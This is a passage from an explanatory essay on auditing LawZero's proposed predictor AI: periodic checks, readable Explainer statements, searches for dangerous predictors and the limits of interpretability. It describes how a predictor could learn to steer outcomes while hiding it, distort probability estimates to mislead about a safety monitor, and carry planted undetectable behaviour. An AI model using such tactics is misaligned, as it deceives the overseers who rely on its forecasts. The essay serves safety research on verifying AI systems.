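- The network cannot go from passing a check to steering before the next check.
- Once the network fails a check, further training takes it back towards passing honestly, not on towards steering.

The first condition is plausible for a network with random initial weights, but less so for a predictor built from an existing language model. The second limits how far apart the checks can be. If the auditor checks every 1,000 updates, the network must need more than 1,000 updates to get from safe behaviour to steering. That number could shrink as the network becomes more capable. Early in training, a network that began to steer might do it clumsily enough for the auditor to notice. Later, it might learn to steer and to hide it at almost the same time, so a check that had never failed before could suddenly stop working.

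The third condition is hard to confirm from the checks, since training against an alarm may remove the signs of steering but leave the steering in place. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the training would be safer than continuing to train until the alarm stops.

Even an honest predictor models its own influence, so an auditor can't treat signs of such modeling as an early warning, as they could with many other systems. The auditor would have to detect when the predictor starts choosing answers by their effects. If Hubinger is right that planning takes little more than prediction does, that change could happen within very few training updates.

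### Reasoning in readable statements

LawZero's design is meant to make the predictor's reasoning readable from the start. A second model, the Explainer, proposes explanatory statements. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how it would affect the answer, then combines these estimates.

For the safety monitor, the Explainer might propose this statement: "The monitor misses forbidden tasks that an agent splits into small steps." Suppose the predictor gives it a probability of 0.25, and gives the monitor a 0.3 chance of success if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. The forecast is then

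0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6.

A predictor that wanted to publish 0.2 couldn't get there just by exaggerating this one weakness. Even if the statement were certain, the forecast would be 0.3. It would have to distort the other estimates as well, for example to

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.2.

That gives the auditor three numbers to question instead of one, and somebody could test directly whether the monitor misses tasks in small steps. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalise inconsistent estimates. They also pass the training signal back through the statements, so an explanation has to improve the predictor's accuracy.

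But the explanation is readable only down to the individual statement. The network still computes the 0.9, and no statement records why it isn't 0.25. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some internal representations may never reach the Explainer because they can't be put into words, and that these could contain beliefs the predictor never expresses. They argue that a hidden planner would either show up in the explanations or have to maintain a coherent pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. But a misleading forecast about one monitor might require distorting only the three numbers above.

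The statements also have to keep their ordinary meanings. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out that their meanings would drift during training. For example, "the monitor works" might come to mean something slightly different inside the network, such as "reviewers will approve of the monitor". He suggested testing for this by comparing how the predictor and an ordinary language model use statements.

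Bengio also argued in the talk that, with enough data and computing power, such a predictor might withhold what it knows but would not confidently assert something false. A forecast of 0.2 isn't a confident assertion, but the auditor can ask the predictor about the probability itself. The statement "Given the training data, the correct probability that the monitor will succeed is below 0.3" is either true or false, and a predictor whose best estimate is 0.6 would have to lie confidently to support its answer of 0.2. However, Bengio and colleagues write in their paper that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some questions, though these become rarer as training continues. The argument is therefore not enough for an auditor who is worried about a few rare questions.

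Bengio and colleagues (2025) also suggest a safeguard of asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no influence. An honest answer should then not depend on its own effects, so any remaining dependence would be suspicious. But the committee that reads the answer is still real, so a network that had learned to favour some outcome could bias its answer to the imaginary question just as easily. The answer would also be less useful for the bank, because it would leave out the panic that the prediction could cause.

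### Searching for dangerous predictors

LawZero's safety bound requires dangerous predictors to be rare among those with a similar training loss. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers could try to refute this claim by training many predictors from independent random starting points, sorting them into narrow bands by their loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that the claim is false, but finding none would not certify that it is true.

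As with planted test models, finding no dangerous predictors in a sample only sets an upper limit on how common they are. To show with 95% confidence that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, researchers would have to examine about three billion and find none dangerous. They would also need a reliable way to tell whether each one was dangerous, which the auditor lacks. And because random starting weights almost never produce an accurate predictor, simple sampling would find almost no predictors in the most important bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help. They conclude that positive certification would require either carefully calibrated sampling or a structural argument for why dangerous predictors are rare.

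Matching pairs of answers, however many, also cannot prove that consequence-invariance holds everywhere, though one mismatched pair refutes it. Bengio and colleagues say that invariance in training is difficult to test or certify from black-box behaviour, and that they may eventually want a weaker requirement. They think it should be possible to write a training objective that is invariant by definition, so that an auditor could check the mathematics and the code. That check would certify the training, but it would not show which predictor the training had produced.

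All of this assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the auditor. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that the person who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no feasible examination will find. This is a worst-case result because it requires someone to conceal the behaviour deliberately. It does not imply that steering which arose by accident would be equally hard to detect. But an auditor can't expect to certify every possible network from its weights alone, so a certificate would also have to cover who trained the predictor and how.

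### How reliable could interpretability become?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study of deception detectors discussed earlier, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. One reason he gives is that current tools always leave part of a network unexplained, so a failure to find deception is weak evidence that there isn't any. He doesn't think testing behaviour is reliable either. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence, in the hope that each will catch some of what the others miss.

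Others expect much more. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Bengio said in his talk that he was more convinced than ever that people can build "completely trustworthy" machines that understand the world very well.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A tool that met Amodei's goal of detecting most problems would be extremely useful, but it would still miss some, so a clean result would not be a certificate. Bengio's confidence comes from how he would design and train a predictor, not from a belief that auditors will be able to read any finished network. For a large predictor already built by ordinary methods, Nanda's pessimism fits the evidence better, since the closest thing to a complete proof covers models with about 8,000 weights.

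It is harder to say how much could be verified in a predictor designed for verification from the beginning. Somani's work gives some grounds for hope, because the changes that made the GPT-2-sized model easier to verify raised its loss by only about 2% over an ordinary version. A more provable network therefore need not be much less capable. But the resulting proof covers a choice between two quotation marks, and the rest of the network is still unexplained. LawZero's case for its own design is theoretical so far. The disagreement will be easier to settle once someone trains a useful predictor of this kind and measures how much of its computation the readable statements account for.
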